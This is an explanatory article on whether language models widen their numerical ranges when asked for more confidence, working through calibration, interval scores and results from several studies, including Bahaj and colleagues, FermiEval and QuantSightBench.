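# Do language models understand confidence, or only follow instructions about it?

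## What should happen to an interval when more confidence is requested?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a numerical question with a single figure or a range. The user can specify how reliable the range should be, for instance by asking for one that has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Specifying a percentage is useful only if changing it changes the range.

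An interval should widen when more confidence is requested, even if the person giving it has learned nothing new. For example, a person without an atlas might estimate that the Danube is about 2,500 km long. If someone asks her for a range that she is 60% sure of, she could reasonably answer 2,250 to 2,750 km. If the request is for 95%, a sensible answer would be 1,900 to 3,100 km, because the allowed risk of a miss has fallen from 40% to 5%. The Danube is in fact about 2,850 km long, so only the wider range contains the true length. The narrower range's miss doesn't count against her, because 60% ranges should miss four times in ten.

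### Terms

The *requested level* is the confidence, as a percentage, that the prompt tells the model its interval should have. *Reported confidence* is the model's own statement of how sure it is of an answer, given as a percentage or phrase ("about 80%", "fairly sure"). Most research on overconfident language models has measured reported confidence. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) instead put a requested level in the prompt, reasoning that developers train models to follow instructions but generally not to introspect. *Elicitation* is how someone asks for a belief, including the wording, the format and the number of questions asked at once.

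*Interval width* is the upper bound minus the lower bound. When answers differ greatly in size, the difference between the logarithms of the bounds is a better measure. A range from one thousand to ten thousand then has the same width as a range from one million to ten million, because both span a factor of ten.

*Coverage* is the share of questions whose true answer falls inside the stated interval (some papers call it the hit rate). It applies to a set of answers, because a single interval either contains the true answer or misses it. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence level requested or reported matches the share of cases in which the model is right. *Overprecision* means giving intervals that are too narrow for their confidence level, such as "95%" intervals that contain the true answer 70% of the time. Psychologists distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence, which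 are overestimating one's own performance and overestimating one's rank among others.

A forecaster who gives the same interval at every requested confidence level can be calibrated for at most one of them. If her intervals contain the truth for 80% of questions, they are right for a request of 80%, too wide for 60% and too narrow for 95%. People come fairly close to doing this. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, report five experiments on general-knowledge questions in which interval width stayed roughly the same across high and low requested levels, so overconfidence was severe at 90% and milder at 50%. When asked directly, participants sometimes put their confidence in a "90%" interval at 50% or less. Since people who can surely tell 50% from 90% also give unchanging widths, such widths alone are weak evidence that a respondent has no idea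 of confidence.

### Two meanings of "confidence interval"

Some papers, including *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), call the ranges a model gives "confidence intervals", a term that already has another meaning in statistics. In statistics, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time over repeated samples. The 95% is the procedure's long-run success rate, not a measure of how sure anyone should be of a particular interval.

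Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use a deliberately silly example to show that a 50% confidence interval need not justify 50% belief. Two observations are drawn from a population. If the first is larger than the second, the interval is the whole number line; otherwise it is empty. Half of all samples will give an interval that contains the population mean, so this is a valid 50% procedure, but nobody who saw either interval would be 50% sure that it contained the mean. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, described their use as "devoid of any 'belief'" about the value.

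A model that gives a range for the Danube has not drawn a sample, so its interval makes sense only as a statement of subjective belief that, given the information it has, there is a 95% probability that the value lies between these bounds. Statisticians call that a credible interval. Credible and confidence intervals often agree numerically, which is probably why the difference is easy to miss. In an example from *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (Stephens, 2023), an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or roughly 0.1 to 0.9. This is also the 95% credible interval, provided that no value in the region was much more plausible than its neighbours before the data came in.

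"Belief" is shorthand here for whatever in the model makes some answers more likely than others. A given model may have nothing that does this consistently.

### Intervals cut from one belief

Suppose the forecaster's belief about the Danube is a probability distribution over possible lengths. The usual central 60% interval leaves 20% of the probability below its lower bound and 20% above its upper bound. The central 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. The length with 2.5% of the probability below it cannot be greater than the length with 20% below it, and the same reasoning applies in reverse to the upper bounds. So the 95% interval must contain the 60% interval, whatever the shape of the distribution. Intervals that sit inside one another in this way are *nested*.

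Professional forecasters routinely work this way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths in the United States, asked each team for central intervals at eleven levels between 10% and 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the intervals for each forecast came from a single predictive distribution.

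The rule needs two qualifications when applied to a language model. Models usually answer with some randomness, so one pair of intervals may break the nesting by chance, and only a pattern over many questions or repeated answers is evidence against the model. Also, a forecaster who is certain of the answer is right not to widen the interval. For example, the correct interval for the number of sides of a hexagon is six to six at every confidence level.

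The size of the widening is easiest to see for a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each bound then lies at a fixed number of standard deviations from the centre:

half-width = spread × multiplier

The *spread*, here the standard deviation, measures how widely the belief about this one quantity is distributed and does not depend on the requested confidence level. The multiplier depends only on that level. The last two columns below work through the Danube example, with a best guess of 2,500 km and a spread of 300 km.

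| Requested level | Probability outside, on each side | Multiplier | Interval (km) | Width (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.84 | 2,248 to 2,752 | 504 |
| 70% | 15% | 1.04 | 2,188 to 2,812 | 624 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.28 | 2,116 to 2,884 | 768 |
| 90% | 5% | 1.64 | 2,008 to 2,992 | 984 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 1.96 | 1,912 to 3,088 | 1,176 |

A forecasting textbook does the same with the Dow Jones share index in its section *3.5 Prediction intervals*. The forecast is 3,830 and the spread is 22, so the 80% interval runs from 3,802 to 3,858 and the 95% interval from 3,787 to 3,873.

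The *level response* is how much the interval for the same question widens as the requested level rises. If the model's belief is normally distributed, the interval should widen by a factor of 1.96 / 0.84, about 2.3, between 60% and 95%, whatever the question is about. The factor is only 1.6 for a belief spread evenly between two hard limits, and more than 2.3 for one with heavy tails, which gives very large errors a real chance. A model that widens its intervals by 1.8 is therefore not obviously wrong, but no difference in shape would justify failing to widen them at all on questions it is unsure of.

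A good forecaster sets the formula's spread according to the question's difficulty and its multiplier according to the requested confidence level. A model may get only one of these right. The next table gives half-widths for an easy question, where the right spread is 50, and a hard one, where it is 300.

| | Easy, 60% | Easy, 95% | Hard, 60% | Hard, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to difficulty and level | 42 | 98 | 252 | 588 |
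| Adjusts to difficulty only (multiplier always 1.28) | 64 | 64 | 384 | 384 |
| Adjusts to level only (spread always 175) | 147 | 343 | 147 | 343 |

A model that adjusts to difficulty only would have a coverage of 80% at both levels. Its intervals are wider on harder questions, and its only fault is that it ignores the requested percentage. A model that adjusts to level only widens its intervals by the right proportion when more confidence is requested, but its "95%" intervals would contain the truth for nearly all the easy questions and only about 75% of the hard ones. Both models are miscalibrated, and an observer could not tell from a single coverage figure which fault was present. Bahaj and colleagues report a pattern that resembles adjustment to difficulty only, with intervals that were wider (relative to the size of the answer) on harder sets of questions but did not widen with the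 requested level. However, comparing whole sets of questions is a loose test of whether width follows difficulty.

### Scoring an interval

Coverage by itself is a poor target, because anyone can reach 100% by answering "between minus infinity and infinity" every time. The *interval score* closes that loophole. It is a penalty, so lower is better, and it adds the interval's width to a charge for missing the truth:

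score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth lies outside the interval)

Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds, and α is the allowed probability of a miss, which is 0.40 at a requested level of 60% and 0.05 at 95%. The second term is zero if the true value lies inside the interval. Otherwise, it adds 5 points at 60%, or 40 points at 95%, for each kilometre between the true value and the nearer bound.

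For the Danube, with a true length of 2,850 km, the 60% interval of 2,248 to 2,752 misses by 98 km. Its score at a requested level of 60% is 504 + 5 × 98 = 994. The 95% interval contains the true length, so its score is its width, 1,176. If the forecaster ignores the requested level and gives the narrow interval when the request is for 95%, the score becomes 504 + 40 × 98 = 4,424. If the forecaster makes the opposite mistake and gives the wide interval when the request is for 60%, the score is 1,176, which is worse than the 994 for the proper answer.

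One river proves little, since the truth might have fallen in the middle of both intervals, and then the narrow one would have scored better at either level. The intervals should be compared by their average score. Moving the upper bound out by one kilometre always adds one point for width, and it removes 2/α points whenever the truth lies beyond the bound. The move lowers the expected penalty as long as the probability of a truth beyond the bound is greater than α/2, which is 2.5% at the 95% level. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at the bound of the central interval. Statisticians call a score *proper* when honest reporting of one's belief gives the lowest expected penalty, and the interval score is proper. If the forecaster's normal distribution for the Danube is sound, her 95% interval has an expected penalty of about 1,400 points, and her 60% interval, scored at the 95% level,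 has one of about 3,180.

When a score is in kilometres or dollars, questions with huge answers outweigh the rest. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numerical forecasting by language models, therefore applies the same formula to the logarithms of the bounds and the true value. This is still a proper score, and an interval that is off by a factor of two receives the same penalty for a town's budget as for a nation's.

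### Two explanations for an interval that does not widen

Bahaj and colleagues found no relation between requested confidence level and interval width in the two models they tested, and named two possible causes. The models may not understand the concept of confidence, so they do not connect "95% sure" with a range that seldom misses. Or they may be unable to adjust their confidence on instruction, whether or not they understand the concept, so the percentage in the prompt does not affect the bounds. Either cause would leave interval width unrelated to the requested level, so this result alone cannot show which is responsible, and other causes may also be at work.

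The harm is the same in both cases for someone who only reads the range. Hospital planners may take the upper bound of a high-confidence forecast as the pessimistic scenario and provide enough beds to meet it. If the model would have given the same bound at 60% confidence, they have prepared for a moderately bad month while believing they had prepared for a very bad one, and they can't tell this from the answer.

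Conformal prediction can correct a model's intervals without changing the model or identifying why they are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues took estimation questions with known answers, measured how far the truth fell outside the model's intervals, and extended every interval at both ends by enough to reach the desired coverage. This raised the average coverage of intervals meant to have 99% coverage from 65% to close to 99%. The coverage guarantee holds only while new questions resemble those used to calculate the correction, and each confidence level needs its own correction. Because the method extends every interval by the same distance, it cannot show which questions are hard. It works best when the model's original intervals are already wider for harder questions.

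How to fix the model itself depends on why its intervals don't widen correctly when more confidence is requested. If the model has the concept of confidence but fails to apply it, clearer wording or training just on widening intervals with the requested level might be enough. If it lacks the concept, rewording the request would not help. Training might still teach it to widen its intervals by the right factors, but users would have little reason to trust its percentages in other settings, including its reported confidence.

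## What did the study that found no relation measure?

Bahaj and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, for an April 2025 paper and found that interval width did not depend on the requested confidence level. Both models were inexpensive, and the researchers could not afford more. Later tests of the same effect use newer models.

The questions came from three collections and all had numerical answers. FinQA tests reasoning over financial data, the medical set requires specialist knowledge, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests general knowledge. Bahaj and colleagues requested intervals at confidence levels of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. They gave the models the same prompt several times because the answers vary between attempts. They then drew one answer at random for each question and level, and repeated the draw ten times. The main results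 below are averages over the ten draws.

### What the prompt told the models

The researchers assembled their prompts from separate parts, such as general instructions, a required format and the question itself. In the part that set the requested confidence level, they asked the model for a lower and an upper bound. The right answer should have only a small chance of lying below the lower bound and only a small chance of lying above the upper one. They ended this part by saying more simply that the model should be, for example, 95% sure that the answer falls between the bounds.

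Psychologists question people in much the same way. In *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran asked Pittsburgh residents about the high temperature on a day one month away. They gave one temperature that they were 95% sure the high would be below, and another that they were 95% sure it would be above. Each bound leaves a 5% chance that the high falls beyond it, so together they make a 90% interval.

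For a requested level of c%, each side of the interval should leave out (100 − c)/2% of the probability. In one text copy of the full prompt, the formula can be read as 100 − c/2 instead. At a requested level of 90%, that gives 55% rather than 5%, which is impossible because 55% of the probability can't lie below an interval while another 55% lies above it. The paper shows the prompt only as a template, with c left as a letter, so we can't tell which number the models received. If they received the wrong one, the prompt's last sentence still gave the right level but contradicted the sentences before it, and the prompt would be partly responsible for any failure to widen the intervals.

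The prompt also included what the paper calls general knowledge about confidence: the less sure the model is, the further apart its bounds should be. The models therefore did not have to infer that uncertainty calls for a wide interval. But this rule does not relate width to the requested percentage. In terms of the formula for a normal distribution, it covers the spread but not the multiplier.

Bahaj and colleagues ran the test with and without an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). In a side experiment, they added hints, such as a statement that the user vaguely remembered the answer, followed by a randomly generated interval.

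### Coverage and correlation

The table gives coverage in per cent at each requested level. The last column is the correlation between requested level and interval width.

| Questions | Model | Step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | No | 7.42 | 6.79 | 6.47 | 5.50 | 6.16 | −0.009 |
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes | 7.55 | 7.35 | 7.33 | 7.16 | 7.04 | 0.003 |
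| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | No | 17.04 | 16.05 | 18.25 | 18.95 | 21.14 | −0.002 |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 19.75 | 19.05 | 20.32 | 20.29 | 21.54 | −0.001 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | No | 49.42 | 47.26 | 48.85 | 47.71 | 48.28 | −0.005 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes | 48.68 | 49.46 | 49.60 | 47.79 | 48.48 | 0.000 |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | No | 60.39 | 59.81 | 60.61 | 60.41 | 60.31 | 0.010 |
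| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 66.91 | 66.25 | 67.69 | 68.00 | 68.49 | 0.012 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | No | 60.03 | 59.30 | 59.33 | 58.70 | 59.40 | 0.003 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes | 58.72 | 59.37 | 58.53 | 57.20 | 57.68 | −0.007 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | No | 68.85 | 68.01 | 68.09 | 68.21 | 67.05 | −0.005 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 81.21 | 80.66 | 80.93 | 80.07 | 79.56 | 0.002 |

A calibrated model's coverage would rise by 35 points between the 60% and 95% columns. The largest measured rise was 4.1 points, for GPT-4o-mini on FinQA without step-by-step reasoning. In nine of the twelve rows, coverage was slightly lower at 95% than at 60%.

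Bahaj and colleagues describe all the models as overprecise. This is true at 95%, where the highest coverage is only 80%, but not always at 60%. When asked for 60% intervals on MMLU, GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step reasoning had a coverage of 81%, so its intervals were too wide. On the medical questions without step-by-step reasoning, its coverage at 60% was 60.39%. Coverage there hardly varied across the five requested levels, and one of them happened to match it, so the match isn't evidence of good calibration.

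Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage by about 12 points on MMLU and 7 on the medical questions. It had little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage, and it did not make either model's coverage follow the requested level.

Coverage on FinQA may have been very low because the models did not see the financial data they were asked about. The listed parts of the prompt include the question but no separate place for the data. If the questions did not contain the data, the models were guessing at company figures. They should then have given very wide intervals, and much wider ones when asked for 95% confidence than for 60%.

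### What a correlation near zero can show

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The twelve values in the table lie between −0.009 and 0.012. They appear to be strong evidence that width did not respond to the requested level, but how strong depends on how the widths were used in the calculation.

Suppose that a set of questions contains 400 with answers in the tens and one about a national budget in dollars, and that a model widens every interval by exactly the right factor as the requested confidence level rises. If an analyst pools all the widths in one calculation, the correlation between level and width is about 0.014, because nearly all the variation in width comes from the gap between the budget question and the rest.

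The derivation is this reference's own calculation and does not appear in the paper. It assumes a model with normally distributed beliefs, whose interval width is twice the spread times the multiplier. Let s be the spread for a question and z the multiplier for a level. Because the model answers every question at every level, s and z vary independently, and so:

covariance of level and width = 2 × mean(s) × covariance(level, z)

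variance of width = 4 × mean(s)² × [variance(z) + k² × mean(z²)]

Here k is the standard deviation of the spreads divided by their mean, a measure of how unequal the questions are. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of level and width. The mean spread and the factor of 2 cancel:

r = covariance(level, z) / (SD(level) × √(variance(z) + k² × mean(z²)))

For the study's five levels, the covariance of level and multiplier is 5.08 and the standard deviation of the levels is 12.8 percentage points, which gives 0.397 for their ratio. The variance of the multipliers is 0.164 and the mean of their squares is 1.994. The correlation for perfect behaviour is therefore:

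r = 0.397 / √(0.164 + 1.994 k²)

| k (inequality of spreads) | Correlation if the level response is perfect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.014 |
| 33 | 0.009 |

Even with equal spreads, the correlation is slightly below 1 because the multiplier does not rise linearly with the percentage. When one question far outweighs all the others in a set of n, k is close to √(n − 1), which is 20 for the 401 questions in the example.

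Values of k this large are realistic for the study. The answer ranges that Bahaj and colleagues list imply that k, calculated from the size of the answers, is at least about 13 for FinQA, 20 for MMLU and 33 for the medical questions. If the spreads are as unequal as the answers, a perfect model's pooled correlation would be at most about 0.022 for FinQA, 0.014 for MMLU and 0.009 for the medical questions. GPT-4o-mini's correlations on the medical questions, 0.010 and 0.012, are slightly above that limit, although its coverage there was far from what a perfect model would achieve. The correlations also varied between draws, with standard deviations from 0.003 to 0.014. If the researchers pooled raw widths, their correlation could hardly distinguish a model that follows the requested level perfectly from one that ignores it.

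The paper does not say whether the researchers pooled the widths across questions or calculated a correlation for each question, or whether they used raw widths or widths relative to the size of the answer. It gives one correlation per condition, describes it as the correlation between confidence levels and interval lengths, and introduces a measure of relative length only in an appendix. This suggests that the researchers pooled raw widths. If they had averaged the correlations within each question, a perfect model would score about 0.98, and values near zero would show a serious failure.

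*Repeated Measures Correlation* explains that an ordinary correlation assumes the errors in different observations are independent, and that several measurements of the same person break this assumption. Pooling five intervals for the same question breaks it too. Comparing intervals within each question avoids both this problem and the problem of scale.

### Why flat coverage is better evidence

Coverage avoids the problem of scale because each question counts once, as a hit or a miss, so a budget in billions has no more influence than a patient's age. GPT-4o-mini's results on FinQA show that the two measures can disagree. Without step-by-step reasoning, its coverage rose from 17.04% at a requested level of 60% to 21.14% at 95%, with a standard deviation between draws of less than half a point at both levels. The correlation for the same answers was −0.002, so it did not reflect whatever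 change in the intervals made more of them contain the truth.

A model whose intervals are far too narrow can still show a clear rise in coverage if it responds to the requested level. For example, a model whose spreads are a third of what they should be, but which applies the right multipliers, would have coverage of 22% at a requested level of 60% and 49% at 95%. If it could also answer half the questions exactly, its overall coverage would rise from 61% to 74% between those levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage on the medical questions without step-by-step reasoning started close to that 61%, at 60.39%, but ended at 60.31%.

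That comparison depends on how many questions have a true answer outside the narrow interval but inside the wide one, because only those can change from a miss to a hit. An answer the model knows outright is a hit at every level. If the model confuses thousands with millions, an interval 2.3 times as wide will still miss. A set with many known answers, many gross errors and few questions in between would therefore give flat coverage even if the model adjusted its intervals perfectly to the confidence level.

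Bahaj and colleagues scored how far the correct answer lay outside the intervals, but the score can't show how common near misses were. They calculated it from the raw distance, so a miss by one unit scores 0.25 whether the answer is 3 or 3 million.

Asking for a higher percentage may have changed the models' intervals without making them more likely to contain the truth. In another part of the study, the researchers merged three of GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same question at the same level into one interval. Taking the union of the three raised average coverage on MMLU from 68% to 76%, with little difference between levels. But with another merging rule, iLWM, coverage on MMLU was 52.24% at a requested level of 60% and only 42.70% at 95%. The rule and the number of answers were the same at each level, so the answers themselves probably differed. Perhaps they varied more from one attempt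 to the next when the request was for 95%.

### The length score

The appendix contains a measure that suits the question better than the correlation. The length score is an interval's width divided by whichever of its bounds is further from zero, so the intervals 2,000 to 3,000 and 2 to 3 both score 0.33. Bahaj and colleagues averaged this score over all questions at a given confidence level. Very large answers cannot dominate the average. Answers the model knows outright add zero at every level, so they do not hide any response to the level.

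The paper plots these averages without marking which belongs to which level. The plots appear to include all five levels and all ten draws. If so, the average cannot have changed with the requested level by more than the range of the plotted values. For GPT-3.5-turbo on FinQA without step-by-step reasoning, the values run from roughly 0.46 to 0.49. If a belief about a positive quantity is normally distributed, an interval that scores 0.46 at a requested level of 60% should score about 0.82 at 95%. The values varied most, proportionally, for GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step on MMLU, where they run from roughly 0.23 to 0.33. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.23 at 60% should rise to about 0.46 at 95%.

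This measure misses any widening of intervals that start at zero, because they score 1 however high their upper bound is. But most of the intervals probably did not start at zero, since the average scores are well below 1. Given the length scores and the flat coverage, these two models probably barely widened their intervals when prompted for more confidence, and the published correlations add little further evidence.

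### Two verdicts on the cause

Bahaj and colleagues give inconsistent explanations for why the widths stayed the same. In the abstract, they leave open which of their two possible causes is responsible. In the discussion and appendix, they attribute the missing correlation primarily to an inability to regulate internal states and self-confidence by following instructions. But in the conclusion, they write that the results indicate "a lack of understanding of internal confidence".

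The conflict remains even if the last phrase refers to a model's grasp of its own uncertainty and not to the concept of confidence, because according to the appendix, the models have some awareness of how hard a task is and of what they do not know.

The case for blaming instruction-following is based on the length scores. For both models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, intervals were relatively widest on FinQA, narrower on the medical questions and narrowest on MMLU. Coverage was lowest on FinQA and highest on MMLU, so the models gave wider intervals where they did worse. Bahaj and colleagues infer that the models have some sense of their uncertainty, and that the failure must therefore be in adjusting to the instruction.

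The length score depends on the kind of number in the answer. A range of 1900 to 1950 for the year of an event scores only 0.03, though it may express great uncertainty. A range of 2% to 5% for a profit margin scores 0.6, and one from −10 to 10 scores 2. A collection with many small percentages or possibly negative answers will therefore tend to have higher scores than one with many dates, even if the model is equally unsure about both. A model could also have learned from its training text that people give wide ranges for some quantities and narrow ones for others, and reproduce those habits without estimating its own chance of error.

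The prompt also weakens the inference, because it included an instruction to widen the interval when unsure. If the models gave wider intervals on FinQA because of that instruction, they did adjust their intervals on instruction, which is the ability the researchers found missing. They may be able to follow a rule about being unsure but not one about a percentage. In the experiment with hints, other text in the prompt could also shift the bounds a great deal. A hint introduced as the user's own opinion raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on FinQA from 18% to 50%. This is little evidence of control over confidence, though, because the researchers generated the suggested intervals around the expected answer, and a model could improve its coverage simply by copying them.

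Even if width follows the model's uncertainty, both causes remain possible. To set the spread, a model has to estimate its uncertainty. To set the multiplier, it has to connect a 95% interval with a lower risk of missing the true value than a 60% interval, and use that connection. A model would adjust its intervals only to difficulty if it lacked the connection or if it had the connection but didn't use it.

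People can fail in the second way, as the unchanging interval widths in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments suggest. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that software developers showed the same pattern when they estimated working times, and that people who give intervals rarely ask how confident they are supposed to be.

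## Do newer models widen their intervals when asked for more confidence?

Two other groups have since asked language models for intervals at several confidence levels. In one test, small commercial models again gave intervals whose width hardly changed with the requested level. In the other, three frontier models (the most capable of their time) widened their intervals at higher confidence levels, but not by enough.

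### Order-of-magnitude questions

Epstein and colleagues published the first of these tests, FermiEval, in October 2025. Its questions come from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and require rough estimates of quantities few people would know. Examples include the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³) and the force on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour (about 10³ newtons). Only the power of ten matters, which avoids the scale problem that makes Bahaj and colleagues' correlations hard to interpret.

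The researchers requested intervals at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% confidence on 500 test questions. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from xAI, and GPT-4o-mini, which Bahaj and colleagues had also tested. The paper's text names the xAI model as Grok-3-mini, but its table of scores lists the newer Grok 4 Fast with reasoning switched off.

Average coverage at a requested level of 99% was only 65%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the dip at 95% may be due to chance.

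GPT-4o-mini's coverage had ample room to improve. If the model's errors were normally distributed and its intervals were too narrow by the same proportion at every confidence level, widening them by the correct factor, 1.57, would have raised coverage from 63% to about 84%.

### What the interval scores imply about width

Epstein and colleagues report interval scores at three levels but not the average widths. The scores still allow a check on whether the intervals changed. Let w be the average width and d the average distance by which the truth lies outside the interval, counting zero for every hit. The charge for a miss is 2/α per unit of distance, so the average scores are:

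- at 90%: w + 20d
- at 95%: w + 40d
- at 99%: w + 200d

If a model gives the same intervals at every level, w and d stay the same, so its 95% score can be at most twice its 90% score, and its 99% score at most ten times its 90% score. It would reach those limits only if the width were negligible compared with the penalty for misses. For a calibrated forecaster with normally distributed beliefs, the expected ratios are 1.13 at 95% and 1.40 at 99%. The last two columns below were calculated for this reference.

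| Model | Score at 90% | Score at 95% | Score at 99% | 95% score ÷ 90% score | 99% score ÷ 90% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.92 | 55.58 | 237.57 | 1.99 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.96 | 63.73 | 321.91 | 2.06 | 10.4 |
| Grok (version unclear) | 28.93 | 59.25 | 318.56 | 2.05 | 11.0 |

All the ratios are close to the limits for unchanged intervals, and those for Claude and Grok are slightly above them. Widening an interval around the same centre can only bring its bounds closer to a truth outside it. A ratio above ten means that either the misses were larger at 99% or the intervals were more than ten times as wide. Coverage barely changed, so larger misses are much more likely. Random variation between answers could have caused them, since a few wild estimates would be enough to raise the average.

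The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is less conclusive, because many of its misses were too large for moderate widening to help. If the scores are in powers of ten, like the answers, its average miss at 99% was about three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand. If its 90% intervals were two powers of ten wide and it widened them by the correct factor at 99%, each bound would move by little more than half a power of ten, and the ratio of the scores would still be about 8. The observed ratio of 8.5 therefore fits intervals that did not change, but it would also fit some widening.

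The required format could also have hidden small changes, because both bounds had to be whole powers of ten. For example, a forecaster's belief might be centred on 10⁶ with a spread of 0.4 of a power of ten. Her 90% interval would run from 10^5.3 to 10^6.7 and her 99% interval from 10^5.0 to 10^7.0, but both would round to 10⁵ to 10⁷. On other questions, the same widening would move a rounded bound by a whole power of ten, so rounding should hide only part of the response across 500 questions.

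The prompt even instructed the model to give a single power of ten as both bounds if at least the requested percentage of the probability lay on it. A model that put 92% of the probability on 10⁶ should therefore have answered with 10⁶ alone at a requested level of 90% and with a wider range at 95%. The prompt also limited replies to fewer than 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which left little room to work out how the bounds should differ.

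Epstein and colleagues suggest that the intervals barely widen because the models reason from a belief distribution with its tails cut off (discussed later with other explanations). They also found that GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities gave much better coverage than its stated intervals, which is evidence about how well the model represents its own uncertainty.

### Forecasting questions

QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026, tests much stronger models. It has 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The researchers generated the questions from articles about outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026, and tested only models whose training data ended before September 2025.

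The models answered in three settings. In the first they saw only the question, and in the second they also received background information. In the third, called the agentic setting, they could search about 320,000 news articles before answering. The main results come from the agentic setting, with a requested confidence level of 90%.

None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. The lowest were GLM-4.7 with 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 with 61.5%, both open-weight models (anyone can download and run them).

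Coverage was much lower for larger answers. Most models had more than 80% coverage for answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% for answers above 100,000, where several fell below 50%. Coverage was also lower on questions that needed more searching, at about 86% when a model finished after one round and 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to difficulty, since models search for longer when a question is hard. If the models had widened their intervals enough to account for difficulty, coverage would have stayed the same.

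### Three frontier models at 80%, 90% and 95%

Qin and Andriushchenko tested GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at three requested confidence levels, in the setting with background information but no search. All three models gave wider intervals when asked for more confidence. But at every level, the intervals contained the true value less often than requested, and the shortfall grew as the requested level rose.

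The researchers plot the interval widths without giving figures, so the paper is better evidence of whether the intervals widened than of how much. If a belief is normally distributed, its 95% interval should be 1.53 times as wide as its 80% interval. The researchers conclude that the models widened their intervals too little, and they base this mainly on the growing shortfall in coverage. The table shows how three imaginary models would perform, assuming that ordinary errors are normally distributed.

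| Imaginary model | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its intervals | 65% | 65% | 65% | 15, 25, 30 |
| Widens correctly, but spreads are 30% too small | 63% | 75% | 83% | 17, 15, 12 |
| Widens correctly, but makes gross errors on one question in five | 64% | 72% | 76% | 16, 18, 19 |

The second model's shortfall shrinks as the requested level rises, so a growing shortfall is evidence that the intervals are not simply too narrow by a constant factor. It does not prove that the response to the level is weak, because the third model widens its intervals by the normal factor and its shortfall still grows. Gross errors are plausible here, given the poor coverage for very large answers. But a forecaster who sometimes makes gross errors should widen her intervals by more than the normal factor, so the real models still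 widened theirs too little for the confidence the user requested.

The interval scores confirm that the intervals changed. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the average score improved at higher requested levels, even though the benchmark penalizes a miss four times as heavily at 95% as at 80%. Unchanged intervals could not have scored better at 95%. The 95% intervals would have scored at least as well under the lighter 80% penalty, so both models would have done better, on average, by giving those intervals when asked for 80%.

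Gemini 3 Pro's score worsened (rose) as the requested confidence level increased, which Qin and Andriushchenko take as a sign that the model widened its intervals less efficiently. That may be so, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with normally distributed beliefs would expect her score to rise by a third between 80% and 95% under the same formula.

### Naming a level

Qin and Andriushchenko also compared a prompt that specified 90% confidence with one that specified no level. Both models gave better intervals with the 90% prompt.

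| | GPT-5.4 coverage | GPT-5.4 score | Opus 4.6 coverage | Opus 4.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No level given | 68.24% | 11.44 | 66.99% | 10.71 |
| 90% specified | 75.33% | 7.32 | 73.60% | 7.00 |

Gains of about seven points on 1,000 questions are too large to be due to chance. The scores fell by more than a third (lower is better), so the intervals were also closer to the truth when they missed.

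This shows that a percentage in the prompt can affect the bounds, but not that the models use its value. "90%" may simply work as a reminder to be careful, in which case "70%" might have widened the intervals just as much. The comparison between 80%, 90% and 95% is better evidence of whether the models use the value, because every prompt in it contained a percentage.

### Does width follow error?

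Qin and Andriushchenko also checked whether models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further from the truth. They took the middle of each interval as the estimate and divided both the width and the error by the true value. For every model, wider intervals tended to go with larger errors, though the strength of this relation varied considerably. They conclude that the models adjust their intervals somewhat to the difficulty of the question.

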